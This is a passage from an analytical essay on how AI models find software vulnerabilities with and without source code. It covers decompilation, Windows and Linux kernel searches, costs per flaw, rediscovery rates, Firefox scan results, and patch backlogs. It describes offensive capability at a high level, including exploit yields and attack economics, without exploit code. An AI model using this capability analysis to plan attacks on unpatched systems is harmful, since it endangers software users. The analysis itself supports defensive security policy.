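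Coverity's approach would work better now than it did in 2014. Researchers could give one AI model the source code of comparable open and closed programs, spend the same amount on each, and publish every confirmed flaw. This comparison would still measure only the flaws that the model can find, but it would remove the differences in effort and disclosure that distort CVE counts. The owners of closed programs would have to let outsiders search their code and publish the results.

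## How well AI tools find flaws without source code

Keeping an installed program's source code secret protects it only if attackers find the binary much harder to work with. Anderson's λ measures how much harder, but the estimate he cited, 3 to 5, is more than twenty years old and describes people working without AI. In 2026 several research groups tested AI models on binaries, and a few tested the same models with and without source code.

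### What compilation removes

Compiling a program removes its comments, and the vendor may then strip the binary, which deletes its symbols, a table of variable and function names that helps with debugging. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) explains that one common optimization copies the body of a function into another function that calls it, so a single function in the binary can contain several from the source.

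A decompiler, such as the free Ghidra or the commercial IDA Pro, turns machine instructions back into something like C, with variables, loops and conditions. Without symbols, it makes up names such as FUN_0013a1f0 and param_1, and it can guess types wrongly. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a named field that comes back as "param_2 + 0x48", meaning whatever sits 72 bytes into the second input.

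Missing type information is a particular problem when looking for memory errors. FreeBSD's source code declares the buffer that overflowed as 32 numbers of four bytes each, so a reader can see that it holds 128 bytes. The binary contains no such declaration, so a decompiler has to infer the size from how the code uses the memory.

Language models can fill in some of what is missing, because they are trained on a great deal of source code and can often guess what a function is for from the text it prints or the constants it uses. *VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) compares decompilers on short programming exercises. Only 15% of Ghidra's output ran after recompiling, and the best result from a model trained to rewrite that output was 60%. But a model can look for flaws in code that doesn't compile. It only needs to understand the program well enough to identify a possible flaw,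 which it can then test on the binary.

The flaw survives compilation, and the binary also contains some information that the source lacks. In FreeBSD, the compiler had left a standard protection out of the vulnerable function. Someone reading the source could have concluded that this protection would block the attack, and Carlini and colleagues noticed it was missing only because they tried to build an exploit.

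### Closed programs that AI has searched

Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from stripped binaries. They then gave it both the reconstruction and the original binary, and asked it to find vulnerabilities and check its ideas against the binary. They ran many agents on each program, as they had with open source. The model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some would let an attacker crash servers remotely, some would give an attacker full control of a smartphone through its firmware, and others would let an ordinary user of a desktop computer take over the machine.

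The team named no products when it published this in April 2026 because vendors had not yet fixed any of these flaws. It also gave no count of flaws or attempts. The results show that a model can do this kind of work on important closed software, but not how much the lack of source code slowed it down.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI agents on twelve components from the core of Windows 11, one at a time. Each agent had a decompiler, a debugger and two virtual machines with no internet access. The prompt named the component and asked for every crash the agent could cause, with no hint about where to look or what type of flaw to expect. An automated judge reran each crash on fresh machines and used an AI model to reject duplicates and wrong explanations.

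The seven models found 248 flaws, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 of them, at about $37 each, and Claude Opus 5 found 56. The three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, each found 13 to 19. Across these and some further runs, 146 distinct flaws still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one the agents had searched. At most 11% of the 248 findings concerned flaws whose fix a model could have seen in training, so memory of published fixes explains few of the findings.

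Crashing Windows is much easier than taking it over, though. The judge classed 64 of the 248 findings as memory corruption that might let an attacker run code or gain privileges, and 70 as crashes only. Three quarters of the findings were in three components that read disk images, and to exploit those, an attacker would have to get someone to open a file or plug in a USB drive. Only 12 were in the components that handle web and internet traffic.

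*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) covers a narrower task, finding flaws in 20 objects in Windows services that run with high privileges and accept requests from ordinary programs. The paper's system, SLYP, starts from a list of the functions that outsiders can call and a description of the type of flaw to look for. It found all 64 vulnerable functions. Two ordinary coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, found 61 and 49, and no conventional analysis tool found more than 35.

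The coding agents did much worse at proving that the flaws were real. SLYP produced a working crash in 67.5% of cases, and the coding agents in none. Once Lee and colleagues gave the agents SLYP's tools for running and debugging Windows programs, they became competitive. So they had mainly lacked tools, which an attacker can build or download. SLYP and related work have now found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, 23 of which have CVE numbers.

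Exploiting a flaw is even harder than finding it. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents that could compare a vulnerable binary with its patched version recovered the flaw 64 to 79 percentage points more often than they exploited it.

### What names and tools are worth

Windows is an unusually convenient closed-source target because Microsoft lets anyone download its symbols, which include function names. Kim and colleagues withheld these names from GPT-6 Sol to measure how much they help. They also tested three decompilers and a condition with no decompiler. Each search stopped after two million output tokens per component.

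| What GPT-6 Sol could use | Flaws found in the 12 components |
|---|---|
| Binary Ninja, with names | 87 |
| IDA Pro, with names | 85 |
| Ghidra, with names | 70 |
| Ghidra, without names | 44 |
| Debugger and command line only | 23 |

The top three figures are averages of three runs, and the other two come from one run each. The commercial decompilers restore more detail. IDA Pro named the field in 14% of the memory accesses the researchers compared, and Ghidra did so in 2%. But most of the commercial tools' advantage came from two components, and that advantage could be due to chance.

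The 37% drop probably understates how much the loss of names matters. With names and Ghidra, Sol had found 46 flaws after one million tokens, while without names it needed two million to find 44. By this measure, names alone made the search about twice as fast. Flaws get harder to find as a search goes on, so halving its speed reduces the number found by much less than half.

That factor is uncertain, since the true loss could be anywhere from 4% to 54% of the flaws. All of the observed loss came from the file system drivers, and in the other components Sol did about as well without names as with them.

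Source code contains more information than names alone, so the full λ for a stripped file system driver is probably above two. Nobody outside Microsoft can measure it, because doing so requires the Windows source code.

### The same program with and without its source

To measure λ properly, researchers would give one model the same tools and budget on a program's source code and on its stripped binary, and record how long it took to find each flaw. No published experiment has done exactly this, but three come close.

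*MobileCybench* (2026) tested AI agents on 13 Android apps. The same agents attacked each app with only the package that users install, and again with the source code visible. They had two attempts at each of 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attack. They succeeded in 36 combinations with the package alone and in 41 with the source. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did equally well both ways, and on two of the apps, agents succeeded in more combinations without the source than with it.

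That gap is very small, but Android apps are an easy case. Most of their code is in a form that keeps many of the original names and types unless the developer removes them. A stripped C program keeps far fewer.

Zheng and colleagues tested stripped C and C++ programs. They collected 20 known memory errors from ten open-source projects, mainly software that reads images, audio and other files. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, found 7 of the 20 in the source code. With extra instructions for reviewing C code, it found 5. A version with binary-analysis tools and its own instructions also found 5, working only from the stripped binaries.

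The two versions with extra instructions found the same number of flaws but had only two in common, so luck played a large part. Investigating each suspected flaw cost about 30% more in the binary than in the source ($1.27 compared with $0.97) and took about 20% longer (246 seconds compared with 200). But the agent suspected only about 7 flaws per program in the binaries, compared with 27 in the source, so it spent roughly a third as much in total on the binaries. It also raised fewer false alarms there.

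Several choices in this experiment made flaws easier to find in its binaries than in those that companies ship. The researchers compiled the programs without optimization and kept only flaws whose traces they could still follow in the binary. The instructions for the binaries were also specific to this type of flaw, while those for the source code were general.

The third comparison is weak evidence on whether AI tools need source code, because the model it tested performed poorly even with the source. Grasso and colleagues trained a small model to label single functions as vulnerable or safe, and ran it on more than a thousand functions from three open-source projects. It caught 28% of the vulnerable functions whether it read the original source or a decompiled version, and in both cases only 14% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

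All three comparisons also have a bias that is hard to avoid. Researchers need source code to make the comparison, so they use open-source programs, and the models may have been trained on that code. A model that has partly memorized a library's source isn't really working without it. A software company could avoid the problem by running the test on its own unpublished code.

The success rates, taken at face value, put source code ahead by a factor of 1.0 to 1.4, and the cost per suspected flaw puts it ahead by about 1.3. Success rates understate λ, as the test with Windows names showed, and most of the weaknesses in these experiments also make λ look too low. For a capable model with a good decompiler, a λ between 1 and 3 seems reasonable, which is mostly below the old range of 3 to 5. A value of 1.2 would fit the Android apps but looks too low for a stripped driver. This estimate is a guess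 from thin evidence, and one careful experiment could overturn it.

The choice of method can matter more than access to source. Zheng and colleagues built Veritas, a system that traces how outside data flows through a binary, uses a model to reason along each path, and then runs the program to check the model's findings. It found 18 of the 20 flaws in stripped binaries, while no agent with the source found more than 7. Veritas caught one flaw that Claude Code, which had the source, dismissed after looking at the right line because it overlooked that each item in a list takes up eight bytes. Veritas also found a previously unknown flaw in closed-source software for macOS. A better system can therefore more than make up for an attacker's lack of source code, although the same system might do better still with the source.

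### Hosted services

An attacker targeting a hosted service has no binary to decompile, so an AI agent can learn about flaws only from how the service behaves. The agent has to log in, send requests, interpret the replies and keep track of a test that may take many steps. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) contrasts this work with detecting a flaw in code.

AI agents can find and exploit many flaws in small web applications without seeing the source code. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tested ordinary coding agents on 104 such applications, covering 26 types of flaw. The agent was given only an application's address and had to break in and retrieve a hidden string. Codex, running on the older GPT-5, solved 70 in each of two rounds and 81 in at least one of them. A round cost about $28, or 27 cents per application. Newer models did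 substantially better with the same simple setup.

This supports Strix's claim that agents can attack running services without seeing the code. However, each application was a small, undefended exercise with a deliberately planted flaw. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of the paper's agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the AI agents raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces. Neither study repeated its attacks with the source code available.

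*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) compares how well AI agents find business-logic flaws in web applications with and without the source code. These flaws are mistakes in the rules a program enforces, such as accepting the same voucher twice. The agents interacted with the application in both settings. Between them, they found 58 flaws with the source code and 41 without it. More than half of the flaws in the benchmark were not found by any agent in either setting.

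Source access therefore raised the number of flaws found by about 40%. That is well short of the "5-10x easier to exploit" that Cal.com quoted from Huzaifa Ahmad, though the two figures measure different things. Every system did better with the source, but some gained six times as much as others, so no single λ fits all models.

How much hiding the code helps depends on the flaw. Agents found 36 of the flaws both with and without the source, so hiding the code might have gained the owner little for those. They found another 22 only when they could read the code, and five only when they couldn't, which is probably luck. For some of those 22, an outsider without the code might have to make an enormous number of requests before finding the right one. Cal.com's January flaw may have been of this kind.

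If Cal.com's flaws resemble those in the benchmark, closing the code would hide about 38% of what an AI attacker could otherwise find. That's a worthwhile gain, and the real one may be larger, because an attacker without the code has to search by sending requests, which the owner of a live service can slow down or block. So secrecy still helps protect a hosted service, though it no longer reliably protects a program that people install.

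### Obfuscation and license terms

A vendor that ships binaries can try to raise λ again by obfuscating them. Obfuscation tools scramble the order of a program's steps or add branches that never run, without changing what the program does. The vendor keeps the readable source for its own scans, so in principle obfuscation hinders only outsiders.

Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, cite an earlier finding that two common obfuscation techniques each cut the success rate of AI decompilation by more than 70%. That finding is from specialized decompilation models several years behind today's best systems. Radey and colleagues say many later studies leave out obfuscated binaries, so there is little evidence on how well current agents handle them. They also note that decompiled code is long. An agent may have to read a large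 program in pieces, and can then miss connections between them.

Tests on puzzles suggest why obfuscation might keep working against AI tools for a while. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges from hacking competitions, where the programs are often deliberately disguised. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62%. On hard challenges, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but failed to work out what it was doing. Of the failed runs that had hit the spending limit, only 10% to 14% succeeded when the limit was raised. If an attacker's model doesn't understand a disguised program, paying for more attempts may not help much. A better model might help, and the models in this test are older than those that searched Windows.

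Licenses are a weaker barrier. Many commercial licenses forbid customers to reverse engineer the software, but a criminal won't be deterred by breaching a contract. The terms mostly restrain people who would have reported what they found. Some vendors make exceptions for them through bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Carlini and colleagues followed the rules of those programs when they searched closed-source software, and Lee and colleagues earned $203,000 in bounties for reports to Microsoft.

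Bounties cover finding flaws, but customers may also want to use AI to repair the software they run. Schneier thinks license agreements would have to change first, because vendors currently decide when patches come out. As AI makes binaries easier to read, a ban on reverse engineering does less to stop attackers, while law-abiding customers still have to wait for the vendor to release a patch.

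## What it costs to find flaws, and whether they run out

Hiding source code makes flaws more expensive to find, perhaps by a factor of one to three for a program that people install. How much that protects the program depends on what a search costs and on whether defenders can use the same cheap searches to remove flaws before attackers exploit them.

### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues paid less than $20,000 for about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD and got several dozen findings. The worst was the 27-year-old flaw, which lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

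The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but that figure leaves out the runs that failed, and nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Someone who set out to find this flaw should have expected to spend roughly $20,000, though one success in a thousand runs is too little evidence to make that estimate precise. Tests that show a cheaper model the vulnerable function and ask what is wrong with it also leave out the cost of searching.

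The price also depends on which flaws the buyer wants. If any flaw is useful, $20,000 for several dozen findings comes to a few hundred dollars each. But an attacker who wanted to take control of OpenBSD machines would probably have got nothing useful for the money, since the worst flaw only crashed them. Searching FFmpeg cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs and found several important flaws besides the sixteen-year-old one.

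The largest search with a published price is OpenAI's search of Linux. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single run that cost $1.2 million and found 948 flaws. Each lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine become its administrator. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the price at about $1,280 per flaw. That is far more than the $37 per flaw that Kim and colleagues paid in Windows, but OpenAI got a working exploit and a proposed patch for each flaw, while Kim and colleagues got only a crash.

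People were much slower at this work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organization RAND, found that experts took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, not counting the time spent finding it. An expert's wages for three weeks would come to well over $1,280.

Simple vulnerability research tasks now cost almost nothing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, the security company Forescout tested 50 models, and DeepSeek 3.2, which anyone can download, cost less than $0.70 for all the test tasks. Mythos Preview was expensive by comparison, at $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. But Forescout's tasks were basic, so we can infer little from them about what DeepSeek would cost to run on OpenBSD, or whether it would find anything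 there.

### The cost of checking reports

A defender also has to pay people to check what the AI finds. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that anyone can cheaply prompt a model to find a "problem" in code, but responding to the report is slow and expensive. The security firm SRLabs uses AI in its own audits, and its *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* identifies expert checking as the main cost. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports because they were spending too much time on bad ones.

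A report takes much less work to check if it includes a test that triggers the flaw. Mozilla says such tests, along with better models, helped turn AI reports from a nuisance into a useful source of bugs within a few months.

A test doesn't show how serious the flaw is, though. When Carlini and colleagues had professional testers review 198 reports, the testers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one grade in 98%. In Anthropic's larger check in May, only 62% of the high and critical ratings held up.

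Developers then have to fix the real flaws. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Attackers avoid most of this work because they don't need to rate flaws, write patches or test new releases.

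### Few flaws or many

All this work makes a program safer only if developers remove a meaningful share of its flaws. About a decade ago, Schneier asked whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. If a program has six flaws, fixing one removes a sixth of them, but if it has 6,000, an attacker who loses one can easily find another.

Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* describes how the security analyst Dan Geer approached the question of whether flaws run out, using a method biologists use to count frogs. For example, a biologist might catch 41 frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go. If she catches 62 a week later and six have marks, then about a tenth of the pond's frogs are marked, and the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424, frogs.

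Developers usually fix the first batch of flaws before anyone searches again, so Aggarwal and Singh use a version for animals that don't go back into the pond:

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

We can estimate how many flaws a program started with by comparing two equally thorough searches. Suppose the first search finds 80 flaws and, once those are fixed, the second finds 60. The second search found a quarter fewer, so the first must have removed a quarter of the flaws, and the program started with 320. If two AI searches find 800 and then 720, the first removed only a tenth, and the program started with 8,000.

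Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the bug bounty company HackerOne, conclude that flaws were probably dense all along and that older methods were too weak to reveal it. The idea is plausible, but they invented the 800 and the 720 to illustrate it. The formula also treats all flaws as equally easy to find. If both searches miss the same kinds of flaws, the estimate omits them and the true total is higher.

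### Is it worth looking for flaws at all?

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, challenged the usual reason for finding and fixing flaws, that it leaves fewer for attackers. Rescorla argued that if a friendly researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, the discovery causes no break-ins. Attackers have to find the flaw themselves or learn about it from someone who publishes it. They can use a public fix to locate the flaw, and many users install fixes late or never.

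The benefit of finding and fixing flaws therefore has to outweigh this harm. That benefit could come from shrinking the supply of flaws or from removing the ones attackers were about to find. Rescorla doubted both. He looked for a decline in four operating systems and also studied the ages of 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002. Even the more optimistic of the two curves that fit the data gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years. He concluded that the supply was practically endless over a product's lifetime, and that two people searching it would rarely find the same flaw.

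Thor Lancelot Simon, a reader of the mailing list where Rescorla announced the paper, objected that the bugs he found were often ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla conceded that the rate of rediscovery needed more study.

A year later, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to estimate how often people independently find the same flaw. The bulletins sometimes credit several people with one flaw, and he checked whether they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. The true rate was probably higher, because the bulletins could only reveal a second discovery made before Microsoft released its patch, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

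Ozment also disputed the claim that the supply of flaws is endless, using flaws found in OpenBSD 2.2, but his first estimate of how many remained was too low. People had found 39 by May 2000, and his two best models predicted that about 4 or 11 remained. He and Schechter later counted 87 flaws in the original code of version 2.3, which came out less than six months after 2.2 and was mostly the same. The supply was shrinking, but far more slowly than the models implied. The models were based only on flaws that people could find at the time, so they had the same weakness as the frog formula.

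His rediscovery data weakened Rescorla's argument more, because a flaw that someone else will soon find is worth fixing even if thousands of others remain. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, similarly argues that a report's value depends on the flaw's severity and on the chance that attackers would exploit it before another friendly researcher reported it.

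### How often two people find the same flaw

Two larger studies in 2017 gave quite different rates:

| Study | Flaws | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws with credited finders | 7.7% before the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 zero-day exploits and their flaws | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% over 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 flaws, including those in Chrome and Android | 12.7% overall |

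Ablon and Bogart had access to a private collection of exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before this happened. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead studied flaws that several parties had discovered independently. Their rates ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. (An earlier version of their paper gave 15 to 20% a year, as CyberScoop reported, and people still quote that figure.)

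The gap exists partly because the studies covered different groups of searchers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private exploits look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who publish their findings. Reading code by hand turns up different flaws than fuzzing does. Herr and colleagues concentrated on severe flaws because vendors keep better records of them. Two of the products they studied, Chrome and Android, attract many people hunting for the same rewards. More than 60% of the rediscoveries they found in those two products came within a month of the first disclosure, which suggests that people were often searching the same places at the same time.

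A rediscovery rate also means little unless the time period is given. Ablon and Bogart's rate rises from under 1% over three months to 40% over fourteen years.

Neither study measured how often attackers secretly find the same flaws as defenders. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public. If two governments had kept the same flaw secret, Ablon and Bogart would not have counted it as a rediscovery.

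Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.7% a year favors attackers. If the flaws are independent, someone with ten secret flaws has a 56% chance of still having all ten a year later. Ablon and Bogart thought the low rate could mean that flaws are dense, hard to find, or both. They also found no clear difference between open and closed source code in how long flaws stayed secret, though their analysis of 127 exploits could easily have missed a real difference.

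### Firefox after repeated AI scans

Firefox is a good test of whether flaws run out, because its developers and outside researchers had searched its public code for decades, and several AI models have now searched it too.

| 2026 | Model | Flaws reported in Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 confirmed vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity |
| April | Mythos Preview | 271 fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them high severity |
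| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 81, all high severity |

The first scan took two weeks, covered about 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. According to Aggarwal and Singh, it found 14 high-severity flaws, almost a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then built its own system for running such scans and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. In April it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

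Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws that nobody had known about and showed that 30 known issues were worse than people had thought, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

Putting the 180 and the 81 into the formula gives an original total of about 327 high-severity flaws, with about 66 still to find, but the formula requires two equally thorough searches of the same code, which these were not. Between the searches, Mozilla fixed many other flaws and added new code, and the second search used a more capable model. The difference in capability can be large. On Linux, GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 flaws, while an earlier OpenAI model with the same tools built them for 166. The number of flaws within reach therefore grows as models improve, even if the code doesn't change.

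The totals for each release don't settle the matter either. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counts 167 security fixes in the October release. (Its headline credits them all to OpenAI's tools, but OpenAI's own count is 81.) Firefox 150's security advisory had only 41 entries, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Three of those entries covered 316 bugs between them. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla has since started to publish a separate advisory for each bug. The number of bugs fixed therefore roughly halved between the two releases, though some of that drop probably comes from Mozilla's faster release schedule since September, which leaves less time for fixes to accumulate between versions.

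Mozilla is optimistic that defenders will eventually run out of zero-days to fix in well-structured software. Its engineers wrote in May that they hadn't yet reached that point but were pleased with their progress. SecurityWeek reported that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said none of the bugs had been beyond an elite human researcher. If he's right, AI is finding ordinary flaws rather than a new kind that never runs out. But ordinary flaws can still be very numerous, and people keep finding them in other well-studied projects. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports an average of about 20 issues per project across 25 projects.

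Even if flaws are dense, developers can sometimes remove a whole group at once. Several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines code from a website, by tampering with objects that the browser's privileged code relied on. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each bug separately. Mozilla's logs record that AI agents later tried the same route many times and failed. Mozilla also plans to scan new code as developers add it, so that new flaws don't replace the old ones.

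### Do AI tools find the same flaws?

The Firefox scans fit Rescorla's view that the supply of flaws is hard to exhaust. His other assumption, that two searchers rarely find the same flaw, looks much less plausible now that many people use similar AI models.

Ozment listed similar tools first among the likely causes of rediscovery, and copies of one AI model are about as similar as tools can be. Carlini and colleagues' agents might have found the same bug hundreds of times if they had not been given separate files to search. About a third of the Linux flaws in OpenAI's run were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). Duplicates made up a similar share of the reports Akrites received. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's Codex flagged patterns in dnsmasq that matched four of the six flaws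 that later received CVE numbers.

These shares aren't annual rates, so they can't be compared directly with the figures from the 2017 studies. Some of the overlap may also come from people building on each other's public reports. Still, the shares are far above the 5.7% that Ablon and Bogart found over a year.

There is slight evidence that AI also finds flaws that skilled people are keeping secret. Pwn2Own is a contest that awards researchers prizes for demonstrating zero-days. Two days before this year's event in Berlin, Mozilla patched a flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six entrants who had planned to attack Firefox withdrew. SiliconANGLE doesn't report why, but they may have been relying on that flaw or on others that Mozilla had fixed that spring.

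But the overlap is far from complete. Cal.com's commercial scanners gave different results, and the two agents that Zheng and colleagues ran on source code and binaries found only two of the same flaws. Similar models can therefore keep rediscovering one group of flaws in a program that has many others. Fixing that group barely reduces the total, but it removes the flaws that an attacker with the same model is most likely to find.

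### What if defenders fix 90% of the flaws?

A simple calculation shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose defenders and an attacker search the same version of a program. The defenders fix 90% of the flaws that current tools can find, and the attacker finds ten of those flaws at random. Each of the ten has a 90% chance of being among the fixed ones, so the chance that all ten are useless is:

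0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

In the other 65% of cases, the attacker has at least one flaw that still works. These numbers illustrate the old argument that an attacker needs only one flaw. To have a 90% chance of stopping this attacker, the defenders would have to fix about 99% of the flaws. If the attacker found a hundred flaws instead of ten, fixing 99% would give the defenders only a 37% chance.

These figures assume that the attacker's discoveries have nothing to do with the defenders'. If both use similar models, some of the attacker's finds will be flaws that the defenders' model was bound to find too. Let s be the share of such finds, and suppose the defenders have fixed them all. The rest are still random, with a 90% chance of a fix. The chance that all ten are useless becomes:

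(s + 0.9 × (1 − s))¹⁰

| Share of finds that the defenders' model also makes (s) | Chance that a given find is useless | Chance that all ten are useless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 98% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The defenders fix 90% of the flaws in every row, but their chance of stopping the attacker rises from about a third to certainty. They gain this advantage only if they run the model and get the fixes to users before the attacker attacks.

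The same reasoning works against defenders if the attacker has a better model, or even a different one. If defenders have fixed only half of the flaws this attacker can find, the chance that they have already fixed all ten the attacker finds is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Early access to a new model can therefore help defenders more than another round of scanning with an old one.

Publishing code probably increases the overlap, because attackers and defenders can give the same model the same files. An outsider who probes a hosted service searches differently from an owner who reads the source, and might find different flaws. The benchmark of business-logic flaws suggests that the difference is modest. The agents found 41 flaws from outside, and an owner who fixed everything they found with the source would have fixed 36 of those, or 88%, close to the 90% in this example.

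An attacker may also need more than one working flaw. Mozilla explains that an attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside Firefox's sandbox and another to escape it. If an attacker has an independent 65% chance of getting through each of two barriers, the chance of getting through both is 42%. Aggarwal and Singh warn that extra barriers give little protection where flaws are dense. If the chance at each barrier is 99.9%, the attacker has a 99.8% chance of getting through both.

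So far we have assumed that the attacker searches the program before the fixes. If the attacker starts afterwards, every flaw they find still works, but only a tenth as many are left. If a flaw cost $500 to find before the fixes, the next one will cost about $5,000, assuming all flaws are equally hard to find. It will probably cost more, because the easy flaws are found first, as in Anderson's K/t. That price might deter someone who scans thousands of small programs for a quick profit, but a criminal group with a valuable target could easily afford it.

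## Whether the flaws that are found get fixed

The calculation above supposed that defenders fix 90% of the flaws that current tools can find. In the largest public record of what happens to flaws found by AI, the share is about 12%. Anthropic keeps this record for the open-source projects it scans, and on 2 November 2026 Anthropic gave these counts:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
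| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sends some findings to one of six security firms, which reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. It sends others straight to the maintainers, sometimes because they asked for unreviewed findings. Nearly two thirds of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers, so those were not among the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed.

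That leaves about 4,100 confirmed findings that had not been sent to maintainers as reviewed reports. Some are duplicates of known bugs, which the firms still count as real, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Roughly 28,000 more candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported, so a long queue forms before maintainers are told about the bugs.

Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports, which is all that "acknowledged" means here, and had patched 12.4%. By 22 May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6.1%, so the share doubled in just over five months. But the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because Anthropic's total grew by about 150 reports a week and the number of patches by about 23. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent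 no more reports.

### What the 12% hides

Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers can't be blamed for not having fixed a flaw they heard about last week. But the 1,596 reports from before 22 May were all more than five months old by November. Even if every one of the 629 patches had been for one of those, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share must be lower, because some patches were for later reports. (This limit is approximate, since Anthropic has revised its totals and misses some patches.)

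Maintainers appear to be fixing the most dangerous flaws first, as they should when they can't fix everything. In May, Anthropic estimated that 530 of its reports concerned high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of those, or 14%. That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports, or 2%. Anthropic also put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so we can't use it to estimate how long the rest will take.

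The unreviewed reports may include false alarms, but probably too few to change the conclusion. The firms rejected about 6% of the findings they checked. At that rate, about 190 of the 3,225 unreviewed reports would be false. The rate could be higher among the unreviewed reports, since the firms check the most serious findings first. Most of the unreviewed reports also described minor flaws. In May, Mythos Preview had rated only 175 of 1,129 as high or critical.

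Maintainers will never fix some of the flaws, for good reasons. A bug may be real but sit in code that attackers normally can't reach, or exploiting it may require more access than it would give. Anthropic counts these "won't fix" findings as real and keeps them in the total once it has reported them, so the patched share can't be expected to reach 100%.

The count of patches is also too low, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic uses Claude to look for these silent patches and may miss some.

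The total used to calculate the patched share has also changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reports fell between the October and November updates because many turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's other findings. Removing the duplicates raises the patched share even though no more flaws have been fixed, and maintainers have already spent time reading the duplicates.

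### What critics made of the numbers

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that although Anthropic had found many flaws, "almost none of them has been patched". He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

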